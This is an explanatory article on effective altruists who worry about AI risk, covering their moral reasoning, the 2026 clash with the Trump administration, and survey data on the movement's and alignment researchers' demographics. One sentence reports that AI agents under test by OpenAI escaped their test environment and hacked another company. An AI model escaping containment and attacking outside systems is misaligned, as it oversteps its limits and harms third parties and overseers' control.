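# Effective altruists concerned about AI risk: who they are and how they reason morally

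## What is being claimed about effective altruists who worry about AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most, and who act on what they find. It began with charities for the world's poor. Many members now work on the dangers of advanced AI, and in September 2026 that work brought them into open conflict with the Trump administration, whose officials called their ideology dystopian and dangerous. Critics on the left had been making other complaints for years. Several of the accusations concern how effective altruists reason about right and wrong. Critics say they reduce ethics to arithmetic, act on the result whatever it is, and behave like a cult. Some of these accusations can be tested, though mostly not as the critics word them.

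### Three communities that overlap

EA has no leader and no formal membership. Its supporters give part of their income to charity, choose careers for the good they expect to do, and argue a good deal about which problems deserve the most resources ("cause prioritisation"). In an explainer by the news agency AFP, carried by The Standard in October 2026, Richard Chappell, a University of Miami philosopher who supports EA, said the movement's three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Work on AI comes under catastrophic risk.

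The rationalist community is distinct from effective altruism but closely related to it. It grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Rationalists mainly want to think well, so they attach probabilities to their beliefs and try to catch their own biases. This doesn't oblige them to give money away, but the two movements share many members and the conviction that preventing human extinction should be a top priority.

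AI safety covers research, policy and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. People in its technical branch, alignment research, try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

A person can belong to any one of these groups without belonging to the others. Some effective altruists buy malaria nets and give no thought to AI, some rationalists have no interest in charity, and some safety engineers have never read any moral philosophy. Many people outside EA also worry about AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Judging by its spending, EA is not mainly about AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, told AFP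 that global health and development has received much more money for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

It is unclear who counts as an effective altruist, even in the case of the best-known figure in the dispute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not one. His sister Daniela, the company's president, has said she does not identify with the term. But she is married to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a leading proponent of effective altruism, and Dario was once Karnofsky's roommate. Whether a finding about "effective altruists" covers people like the Amodeis depends on whether effective altruists are identified by what they call themselves, as they nearly always are in surveys, or by their personal ties.

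### How a poverty movement came to AI

The starting point is an argument the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. He argued that if you should ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you, you should also give up comforts to save a child abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income.

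Effective altruists' concern for people far away led to concern for people far in the future. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the movement's ideas to Singer's utilitarianism, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, and early research on AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These ideas gave rise to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care especially about existential risks, which are dangers that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

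A writer in The New Republic says that malaria nets cost $2 to $5 each and that every 600 nets save one child's life, or $1,200 to $3,000 per life. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, and that some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected benefit is 10¹² × 10⁻⁶, or a million lives. Saving that many lives with nets would cost $1.2 billion to $3 billion, so by this reasoning, any project that achieves the reduction for less does more good per dollar. The conclusion depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure, and on counting people who may never exist the same as people alive now.

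Effective altruists can worry about AI without counting future people. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same project is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, and it saves more expected lives per dollar than the nets if it costs less than about $10 million. This case is much weaker, but it doesn't need longtermism, and it is stronger for those who think the danger is larger and nearer. Singer has come to a similar view. In his column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), he complains that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction, but argues that controlling AI is no longer a long-term question.

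Effective altruists acted on this argument by funding and joining AI companies. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often in safety teams. The movement's most visible donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was also an early investor in Anthropic. His exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

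### The moral theories

Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes. In utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. Deontologists hold that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results, because people have duties and rights. Virtue ethicists begin with character and ask what an honest, kind or courageous person would do.

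Suppose you have promised to repay a friend $3,000, but the money would save a child's life if you sent it to a malaria charity instead. A utilitarian will tell you to send it, unless the damage to your friend and to trust outweighs a life. A deontologist will probably answer that the money is not yours to give. A virtue ethicist will ask what sort of person treats a friend's money this way, and what sort of person can think about the child and feel nothing. Many people find some truth in all three answers. Philosophers who deliberately divide their confidence among several theories say they are acting under moral uncertainty.

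EA does not logically require utilitarianism. A deontologist can keep every promise and still ask where their spare money would do the most good. Longtermism is a claim about priorities, and people can also reach it from more than one moral theory, although the arithmetic above comes most naturally to a consequentialist.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies broadly agreed with him. President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax.

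The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. Nolan and Forlini also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". They add that the movement is easy to caricature as elitist because its members are mostly young, white, male and left-leaning.

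The fullest statement of the case is a memo that Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained for Axios and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House, though it circulated there and AFP called it a White House memo. The adviser accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. *What Is Effective Altruism*, in the newsletter Dossier, makes the point more abstractly, saying that EA "subordinates ordinary moral obligations" towards family, God, country and truth to "utility", and is "a secular cult". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es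 el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, written for the Spanish agency EFE. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also criticised effective altruists, telling Curi and Caputo that their beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

Most of the memo's list is about who counts morally, and hardly any of it is about how people reason. Someone could believe tentatively, with exceptions and after years of doubt, that a foreigner's life matters as much as a citizen's, while someone else could rigidly put family first. The Dossier passage comes closer to a charge about reasoning, since it describes one value overriding all the others.

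Left-wing critics more often target money and power. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), argues that effective altruists' concern increasingly extends only to other effective altruists. The economist Elizabeth Scharpf, who founded a social enterprise, makes a related complaint from outside the left in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026). The sharpest recent criticism of effective altruists' moral reasoning is the essay in The New Republic, which attacks a "totalizing moral structure" and the belief that there is "an objectively correct way to live". Its example is a programme that costs $10,000 a week and helps former prisoners find work. The same sum spent on mosquito nets might save as many as eight lives, so someone who strictly compared the two would conclude that the programme does less good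 than it could, and perhaps that running it is immoral.

Those are two separate conclusions. Anyone who compares charities by lives saved will accept that the nets do more good. Calling the jobs programme immoral also requires believing that it is wrong to do anything less than the best. That is a demanding form of consequentialism, and a person can reject it while still giving to GiveWell's charities. The New Republic's author concedes that this way of thinking is not universal in the movement but does not say how common it is.

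The Economist gave a mixed verdict in an editorial that the Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. Its editors called the picture of a fanatical and cultish movement "too crude", and praised effective altruists for forecasting AI's rapid progress and for their readiness to debate any topic, however controversial. They also warned that effective altruists "boil ethical behaviour down to an optimisation problem", play down duties such as keeping promises, and enjoy conclusions that should make them suspect an error in their reasoning. People who believe that they act for trillions, the editors wrote, "may end up justifying all sorts of atrocities". The praise is compatible with the criticism, because someone who will debate anything seems flexible but may still hold the same optimising theory after every debate.

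The replies from EA organisations were mild. Robinson said that the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misread them honestly, and that its members could explain better how they handle trade-offs. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it good that EA has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. Singer was angrier. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he rejected "bad faith attacks" and pointed to the more than 340,000 lives that donations through GiveWell should save. In his Project Syndicate column, he also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with EA, in which 61% would direct the movement's resources to relieving the present suffering of humans and animals, and 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that concern about AI has since grown considerably,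 both inside and outside the movement. Singer's evidence is relevant to whether EA does good and whether it is only about AI, but it does little to answer the complaint about moral reasoning, because people who reason rigidly can also save lives.

Ordinary members disagreed about whether to respond to the attacks. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a discussion on the movement's online forum, a conservative effective altruist called them the worst publicity crisis in EA's history and wanted a vigorous defence. Others thought the FTX collapse had been far worse, or that replying would only attract more attacks. One participant remarked that utilitarianism and consequentialism seem perfectly normal inside EA but "scandalously bizarre" to a typical suburban family. This is one insider's impression, from a self-selected group of commenters, but it suggests that critics did not invent the link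 between EA and these theories.

### What "rigid moral reasoning" could mean

Psychologists have concepts close to moral rigidity, but they fit this case badly. Donelson Forsyth's 1980 questionnaire on ethical positions measures how far people doubt that universal moral rules exist and how strongly they believe that one should never harm others. His "absolutists" believe in universal rules and refuse to do harm. His "exceptionists" also believe in universal standards but will accept some harm to prevent worse, which describes a utilitarian much better. In the 1990s, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied "protected values", which people refuse to trade for any gain, whereas a consistent utilitarian will trade anything for enough wellbeing. By both concepts, a rigid person would refuse to break a promise to save a life, but critics of EA worry about people who would break it.

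The charge of rigidity can still make sense when applied to a person's basic moral principle. Someone who breaks any ordinary rule when the benefits outweigh the harms may treat "maximise wellbeing" as a rule without exceptions. Milton Rokeach's older idea of dogmatism concerns how closed people are to revising their beliefs, and is meant to apply whatever those beliefs are. Both utilitarians and deontologists can be dogmatic in this sense. "Rigid" therefore covers at least four separate claims about effective altruists, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

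One possible claim is that effective altruists all hold the same moral theory. Alice Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) says EA began as an application of consequentialism. Quillette's *how effective altruism lost its way* (2023) says the movement is not exclusively utilitarian, though many members endorse something close to it. A survey could test the claim. If almost everyone named utilitarianism and gave the alternatives little credence, that would support it. Sizeable groups of deontologists and virtue ethicists, or many people who divide their confidence among theories, would count against it. But "consequentialist" is a broad label, and two people who choose it may disagree about whether animals or future people count. Agreement alone would also be weak evidence of rigidity, since people can reach the same view by thinking carefully.

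**Application without exceptions.** The worry is that effective altruists follow utilitarianism even when it permits harm. Psychologists separately measure two utilitarian principles. Impartial beneficence is the principle that one should help whoever can be helped most, whether near or far, kin or stranger. Instrumental harm is the principle that harming some people is acceptable when it benefits more people. The memo's "shrimp over families" is a complaint about impartial beneficence, while The Economist's atrocities would require instrumental harm. High scores on impartial beneficence alone would therefore not support the claim. Evidence that members consistently endorse harm where utilitarianism favours it and common morality forbids it would support the claim. Evidence that they reject harm in those cases, or keep promises and respect rights even when doing so reduces the total good,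 would count against it. Bankman-Fried is the usual example, but one man's fraud cannot show how common such reasoning is, even if he did reason that way.

**An inflexible thinking style.** This claim is about how they think in general, not specifically about ethics. Low scores on tests of open-minded thinking, or an unusually strong need for quick and certain answers, would support it, and the opposite results would count against it. They have to be compared with people of similar education, because otherwise any difference may only reflect the effects of university education. Effective altruists and rationalists also admire open-mindedness, which gives them a reason to report it in themselves, so tasks that require people to weigh evidence against their own side are better evidence than questionnaires.

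Finally, members may refuse to change their minds. Positions that stayed fixed despite strong contrary evidence would support this, as would reports that dissenters lose friends, jobs or funding. Recorded changes of view would count against it, but moves away from the group's opinion are better evidence than moves towards it, which conformity would also produce. For example, Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an EA conference in October 2026, told AFP that he had found the movement's turn to AI off-putting and had been "totally wrong", but his new view was one that those around him already held. It also matters whether people revise their forecasts or their values. A utilitarian who switches from malaria to AI after seeing new systems has changed a belief about the world but kept the same moral theory. A survey of current members will also miss anyone who changed their mind and left.

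## Who takes part in effective altruism?

Nearly all the numbers on who takes part in effective altruism come from one questionnaire, the EA Survey. Two small groups within the movement, .impact and Charity Science, released the first in May 2014. Hurford, Reese and colleagues write in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that the aim was to understand the community better and to learn how to promote EA. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, now runs the survey, and EA organisations use the answers in their own planning. Effective altruists are therefore surveying their own movement, partly to help it grow. That matters less for a count of men and women than it would for a question about how open-minded people are.

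The latest full survey round with published results dates from the end of 2024 and had 2,078 respondents. Rethink Priorities planned the next one for 2026. David Moss, who leads its survey work, lists only reports on the 2024 round up to January 2026, and Ballan was still summarising that round in February in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. Other surveys have been launched between full rounds. Rethink Priorities introduced a shorter supplementary survey in *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment* (2023), and Rethink Wellbeing opened one on mental health for 2026.

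### An open invitation

Rethink Priorities' *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely", and respondents could share a link with friends. The main part of the survey took about ten minutes. One randomly chosen respondent would win $1,000 to give to charity, and people who had answered in 2022 could have some of their old answers prefilled.

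The survey is advertised through separate links so that analysts can see where respondents come from. For example, Rethink Priorities (2022) used a separate link to advertise an earlier round on LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalist community. In 2024, 29% of respondents arrived through a direct email, 18.5% through the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. The respondents are a convenience sample, because they chose to answer an open invitation rather than being selected at random.

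Sampling effective altruists at random would require a list of them, and EA has no membership roll. The analysts could sample subscribers to the main newsletter or users of the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, but neither group is representative of the whole movement. In the earliest years they did take a random sample from the main EA group on Facebook, but they have since stopped because that group is no longer representative either.

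Effective altruists are hard to find by surveying the general public. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 6,000 Americans for another purpose and found around 150 who plausibly knew what effective altruism was. Perhaps one to three of them seemed at all engaged with it. At that rate, finding a thousand effective altruists would require surveying two to six million people.

Nobody knows the true make-up of EA, so the analysts can't correct a lopsided sample in the standard way, by weighting the responses. A pollster who reaches too many pensioners, for example, can give each of them less weight because the census shows how many pensioners there are. The analysts can only ask how much a result would have changed if they had reached different people.

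### How much could the missing people matter?

People with a loose connection to the movement are the most likely to be missing from the survey. It asks respondents to rate their engagement from 1 (has heard of EA but does nothing with it) to 5 (heavily involved, for example leading a local group or working at an EA organisation). People at level 3 follow EA podcasts or events and sometimes consider EA principles when choosing a career or a charity.

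Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* estimates what fraction of effective altruists at each engagement level responded. Of 28 staff members at EA organisations who answered a poll, 11 had taken the survey. The survey's respondents included 613 self-described EA Forum members, compared with about 1,522 active accounts, and 907 members of local groups, whose organisers estimated 2,124 regular attendees. All three comparisons suggest a response rate near 40%, but staff, forum users and group members are mostly at levels 4 and 5. The analysts had to guess the rate for level 3. A rate of 30% implied about 4,800 effective altruists at level 3 or above in 2019, and a rate of 10% implied about 9,600. Their best estimate was 6,500.

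The 2024 answers can show what such a gap does to a percentage. That year 28.7% of respondents said that their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important problem. The figure was 42.4% among the highly engaged (levels 4 and 5) and 11.7% among the less engaged (levels 1 to 3), which implies that about 55% of the sample was highly engaged. Take 1,000 such respondents, 554 of them highly engaged and 446 not. If the survey reached 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, they stand for 554 ÷ 0.4 = 1,385 people and 446 ÷ 0.1 = 4,460 people. The highly engaged are then only about 24% of the community, and the corrected figure is

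0.237 × 42.4% + 0.763 × 11.7% ≈ 19%.

So the published 28.7% would be too high by almost ten points. If the survey reached 30% of the less engaged, the corrected figure would be 26.5%, only about two points lower than the published one. This example applies 2019 rates to 2024, and people at levels 1 and 2 probably respond even less often, so it illustrates the size of the problem but is not a better estimate.

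The error equals the sample's overstatement of the share of highly engaged people (here 32 points) multiplied by the difference between highly engaged people and the rest on the trait in question (here 31 points). If a trait is equally common at every level of engagement, this error is zero, however much the sample over-represents highly engaged people. Sex seems to vary little with engagement. In the 2024 data, Moss found that 36.9% of people working at EA organisations were women or non-binary, compared with 29.1% of everyone else. If the same gap separated the highly engaged from the rest, correcting for it would raise the estimated share of men by only two or three points.

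Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* offers another check by comparing people who reached the 2020 survey by different routes. Men were 59% of those who followed a link someone had shared and 84% of those who came from LessWrong or the Reddit forum of Slate Star Codex, the predecessor of Astral Codex Ten. The median age varied only from 26 to 31, and the White share from 76% to 88%. But the share living in the United States ranged from 22% among people who came through local groups to 65% among those from LessWrong and the Reddit forum. The analysts think the true figures lie within narrower ranges, since the extremes would hold only if the whole community resembled the visitors of a single website.

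Researchers also looked at reluctant respondents to the survey, on the theory that people who barely agreed to answer are the most like people who didn't. Among those who declined to be contacted for the next survey, 60% were men, compared with about 74% of the others. This suggests that the survey overcounts men, but a comparison with staff of EA organisations suggests that it undercounts them. Men were a majority in every subgroup, so an estimate of about two-thirds men, give or take several percentage points, seems fair. Nobody knows whether unhappy members are under-represented, because they may ignore the survey or be especially keen to complain in it.

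### The respondents of 2024

In the 2024 round, 68.8% of respondents were men, 26.3% were women and 4.9% were non-binary or described themselves in another way. Three-quarters were White and 10.3% were Asian. The median age was 31. 70% placed themselves on the left or centre left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre right, while 7.3% chose "libertarian". Journalists who describe the movement as mostly young, White, male and left-leaning are therefore correct, at least about the people who answer surveys.

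Whether it is unusual that 75% of respondents were White depends on the comparison, and no single country is the right one because respondents were spread across many. About 34% lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 82% of people gave a White ethnicity, and in the 2020 American census, 62% gave White as their only race. For a movement spread over those places, 75% is ordinary. It is much less ordinary compared with the people the movement most wants to help, since only about 7% of respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, where most people live and where GiveWell's charities work.

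Effective altruists are further from the norm in age and politics. The median American is about 39, even counting children. In Gallup's polling for 2024, 25% of American adults called themselves liberal and 37% conservative. Effective altruists differ even more in religion. The survey rotates its questions on religion, politics and diet to save space, so the latest figure on religion comes from Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, in which 79.8% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. The share with no religion was 37% in the census of England and Wales, and 29% among American adults in Pew Research Center's large survey of 2023–24.

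Respondents' diets are perhaps the oddest result. In 2024, 25.5% were vegan and 20.3% vegetarian, while in a 2023 Gallup poll only 1% of Americans called themselves vegan and 4% vegetarian. Diet is better evidence of people's moral lives than age or sex, since changing it usually takes some effort. Many effective altruists evidently act on their concern for animals at every meal, though this doesn't show that they reason about it rigidly.

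Many respondents also attended well-known universities. Of the 1,652 who named one, almost 30% had attended a university in the global top 25 and almost 80% one in the top 200. The University of Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. These universities teach in English and EA groups have recruited heavily at them, which explains part of the pattern. The exact percentages are uncertain. In the 2022 round, Sleegers and Moss found that only 18.4% had attended a top-25 university and 61.3% one outside the top 250. A community can't change that much in two years, so the difference probably comes from how the analysts counted people who named several universities or none. Both counts show a far higher share of elite university graduates than any general population would.

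The movement is less concentrated in Silicon Valley than its reputation suggests. The San Francisco Bay Area accounted for 5.7% of survey respondents and London for 6.7%, and most respondents lived outside the major hubs. The most involved people do cluster. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves at the highest level of engagement, as did about half in Washington and London, so the people at an EA office in one of these cities would differ from the survey's respondents as a whole.

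Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid quoted in The Standard, thinks effective altruism appeals more easily to engineers, software developers and entrepreneurs than to humanities graduates because it is built on data. Another possible explanation for who takes part is that other people have never heard of it. In the discussion below the 2022 report, Moss cited an American survey in which about three men had heard of effective altruism for every two women, and about two Democrats for every Republican.

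If everyone who had heard of the movement were equally likely to join, the survey should show the same ratios as among people who have heard of it. But men outnumber women among respondents by 2.6 to 1, and the left outnumbers the right by almost 16 to 1. Unequal awareness may explain a good part of the gender imbalance, but it leaves most of the political imbalance unexplained, even allowing for the awareness figures covering only Americans and party not being the same as ideology. Conservatives who hear about EA must find it less attractive, feel less welcome in it, or both.

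Those who commented on the 2022 report disagreed about how to interpret effective altruists' strong skew to the left. One, who placed himself on the centre right, said effective altruists would suspect discrimination if a skew this strong concerned race or sex. Another thought the skew was an artefact, because educated urban professionals call themselves "left" or "centre left" to signal belonging, while most of them actually believe in technocratic liberalism. A single question about left and right can't settle this. The skew matters for the charge of rigidity mainly because people who agree on politics and religion may seldom hear certain objections from a friend. The demographic questions don't measure whether they also agree on moral theory.

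### Ten years of change

Since the first surveys, the movement has become a little less male and less White, and steadily older, though comparable figures for ethnicity begin in 2017.

| Survey | Men | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | – | 25 |
| 2015 | 73.8% | – | 26 |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 80.5% | 28 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
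| 2022 | 66.2% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 31 |

The share of men fell until 2018 and has fluctuated since then without a clear trend. The White share has fallen more steadily, though the size of the drop depends on the starting year, and Sleegers and Moss regard 2017 as an outlier in several respects. Counting from 2018, the White share fell by about eight percentage points in six years.

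The median age rose by six years over a decade. If the same people had stayed and no one had joined, it would have risen by ten, so younger newcomers must have replaced some of the older members. But the average age at joining has also risen, from about 25 in the early years to about 28 recently. EA is becoming less of a campus movement, with students falling from 37% of respondents in 2020 to 23% in 2024.

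People who joined EA more recently are also more likely to be women. This could mean that EA now recruits more women, or that women leave sooner than men. Sleegers and Moss illustrate the second possibility with a case in which 50 men and 50 women join every year, and five men and ten women from each year's intake then leave annually. A survey would find the highest share of women among the newest members, even though recruitment had never changed. To tell the two explanations apart, they followed each year's intake through successive surveys. If women were leaving faster, the share of men within an intake should rise from one survey to the next. They found no consistent rise, which favours the recruitment explanation.

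The ways people first hear of EA have also changed. In 2014, 39% of respondents had first heard of it through LessWrong, but by 2024 the figure was in single digits. The most common sources are now personal contacts (17.9%) and 80,000 Hours (15.8%). LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten bring in men more often than women, so LessWrong's decline as a source may be part of the reason the movement is less male than it was. The small rise in the share of men after 2022 could be due to Astral Codex Ten sending many people to the survey. The share of respondents who had first heard of EA through that blog nearly doubled, to 8.4%, but it was only 4.6% when the analysts excluded everyone who had reached the survey through the blog.

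### Did the left walk out?

The political results changed more sharply. The left and centre left together fell from 76.8% of respondents in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The share who called themselves simply "left" fell from 37% to roughly 26%, while the centre left grew. Over the same two years, the total number of respondents fell by 42%, from 3,567 to 2,078. One reader of the 2024 results connected the two declines, suggesting that many left-wing members had quit over the movement's scandals. He found this more plausible than a mass political conversion.

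The fall in survey respondents between 2022 and 2024 is weak evidence that people left the movement. The 2020 round had 2,056 respondents, nearly the same as 2024, so 2022 is the unusual year. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% more people engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025 than in 2024, which also counts against a simple collapse. That growth doesn't show who left earlier, but it means the 2024 survey misses many newcomers.

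The analysts could run a better test by looking for the same individuals in both years, because just over 90% of respondents in each round logged in to an account or gave an email address.

| Answer in 2022 | People | Not found in 2024 | Found, with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,013 | 77% | 68% |
| Centre left | 1,083 | 73% | 84% |
| Centre | 210 | 74% | 85% |
| Centre right | 61 | 85% | too few |
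| Right | 18 | 83% | too few |

People on the left disappeared slightly more often than people on the centre left, by about five percentage points. People on the right disappeared more often still, though there were very few of them. Of the 228 people on the left whom the analysts found again, 61 (27%) now called themselves centre left, while only seven of 292 people on the centre left had moved to the left. If people were choosing at random between two similar labels, about as many would have moved in each direction.

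The published counts allow a rough comparison of how much dropout and changed answers each reduced the share choosing "left". Of everyone who gave a political position in 2022, 37% chose "left". Of those who reappeared in 2024, 34% had chosen "left" in 2022, so uneven dropout lowered the share by three or four points. Only about 24% of this same group chose "left" in 2024, so changed answers lowered it by roughly another ten. Among people the analysts could follow, changed answers had more than twice the effect of dropout.

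People who were not found may have left EA, skipped the survey, or used a different email address. Skipping alone could explain most of the missing. If 40% of engaged members answered each round, and answering once made nobody more likely to answer again, 60% would go missing between rounds even if nobody left, and the share would be higher among the less engaged. People who have answered before are probably more willing than average to answer again, so some of the missing very likely did leave, but the survey can't show how many or why.

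People who quit in disgust as soon as FTX collapsed may also be missing from the 2022 figures. The collapse came in November, and Rethink Priorities planned to keep that year's survey open until the end of the year. The tracking doesn't cover left-wing people who would once have joined but now don't. Their absence would lower the left's share even if nobody quit.

The people who moved to the centre left may have changed their views, or kept them while the word "left" came to mean something they disliked. There is no comparison group to show whether similar people outside EA moved as well. Of the 228, only four ended up in the centre and one on the centre right.

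## Who works on AI safety?

The EA Survey leaves out AI safety researchers who feel no attachment to the movement. The most detailed look at alignment researchers, whether or not they feel attached to it, comes from AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment research team. The company ran two surveys in early 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) draws on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. For the other survey, the company recruited about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work.

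### AE Studio's two samples

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting a link to a Google form on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Respondents described themselves and their role, answered standard questionnaires on personality and moral values, and rated statements about their field. They then guessed how their community as a whole would rate the same statements. For each eligible response, AE Studio gave $40 to an organisation the respondent chose.

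Alignment researchers were eligible for a charity donation if they currently had grant funding, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The donations totaled $10,280 and covered 257 responses, 93 from alignment researchers and 164 from effective altruists. About a quarter of the alignment sample and a third of the EA sample therefore seem not to have met AE Studio's criteria, unless some of them didn't pick a charity. AE Studio kept everyone in and reports that stricter filters left its main results unchanged. In a later exchange with Rethink Priorities, it described its EA sample as almost entirely highly engaged, but the donations suggest that a smaller share was.

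| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists outside technical alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 125 | about 250 |
| Age | most under 30 | most over 30 |
| Men | 84% | 60% |
| Men for each woman | almost 9 | about 2 |
| Progressive to some extent | about 55% | about 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |
| Involved for two years or more | about 40% | about 65% |

The sample of 125 was 84% men, with a reported ratio of almost nine men to each woman. That ratio implies that about 9% were women and about 7% gave another answer or none, or roughly 105 men, a dozen women and eight others. The EA figures also include a third group, with 60% men, about 30% women and about 10% others.

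AE Studio's sample included only a dozen women, too few to support firm conclusions. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of women could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%. The company also reports that women in the sample were slightly less inclined than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and more eager to involve other disciplines. Those gaps could have disappeared if a few people had answered differently. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 hand-picked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and found no significant differences between men and women. This is also weak evidence, because on average 85% of the experts agreed with each practice, which left little disagreement that could have split by gender. We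 don't yet know whether a more gender-balanced field would think differently.

The two samples in AE Studio's data differ more clearly in politics. Of the effective altruists, 80% called themselves progressive, which is consistent with the strong lean to the left in the EA Survey. Alignment researchers were much more varied. Nearly half did not call themselves progressive, though very few of these were conservatives, and many respondents wrote in their own labels.

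### Who answered, and who didn't

One commenter on AE Studio's write-up worried that a single training programme, AI Safety Camp, had skewed the results. The commenter had learned of the survey in the Slack workspace of the Camp, which introduces newcomers to alignment research and whose funding was then uncertain. People there had a strong reason to respond, because each eligible response could earn the Camp $40, and 37 of the 93 donations from the alignment survey went to it. AE Studio replied that the Camp had publicly asked for money, which might explain why so many respondents chose it, and that only seven of 124 respondents had said they were involved with it.

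Excluding these seven people would change the gender figure little, leaving the share of men between 83% and 89%, depending on how many of the seven were men. More respondents may have had ties to the Camp, since they did not have to mention it. This kind of skew affects opinions more than demographics. The same commenter filtered the published data and found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or drastically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

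The website where people saw the survey could explain more of the gender skew than the Camp does. In the 2020 EA Survey, 84% of respondents who came from LessWrong or the related Reddit forum were men, the same as AE Studio's figure for alignment researchers. If most of the alignment researchers found AE Studio's survey through LessWrong, some of the skew may reflect the site's readership rather than the profession.

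Among respondents who named an employer, some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Redwood Research (a non-profit alignment laboratory), but none listed Google DeepMind, which has one of the larger safety teams, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Not all respondents were beginners, since 18% of the sample said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

AE Studio's EA sample was 60% men, while the EA Survey found 69% later the same year. AE Studio excluded technical alignment researchers, who are mostly men, and this should lower its figure. But the exclusion would explain the whole gap only if more than a third of the EA Survey's respondents were alignment researchers. That is very unlikely, since only 28.7% gave full-time work on any important problem as their main way of doing good. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in who saw each invitation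 and chose to respond.

### A larger and less technical field

AE Studio's samples are now more than two and a half years old, and the makeup of the field has changed since. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, rising to 600 and 500 by 2025. (These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.) Non-technical work grew from a quarter of the field to almost half. The author built the estimate from a list of known organisations and, when a reader pointed out some that were missing, conceded that the search had not found them. The totals are therefore probably too low, but even many omissions would not erase the change in proportions. A survey limited to technical researchers, as AE Studio's was, now misses nearly half the field.

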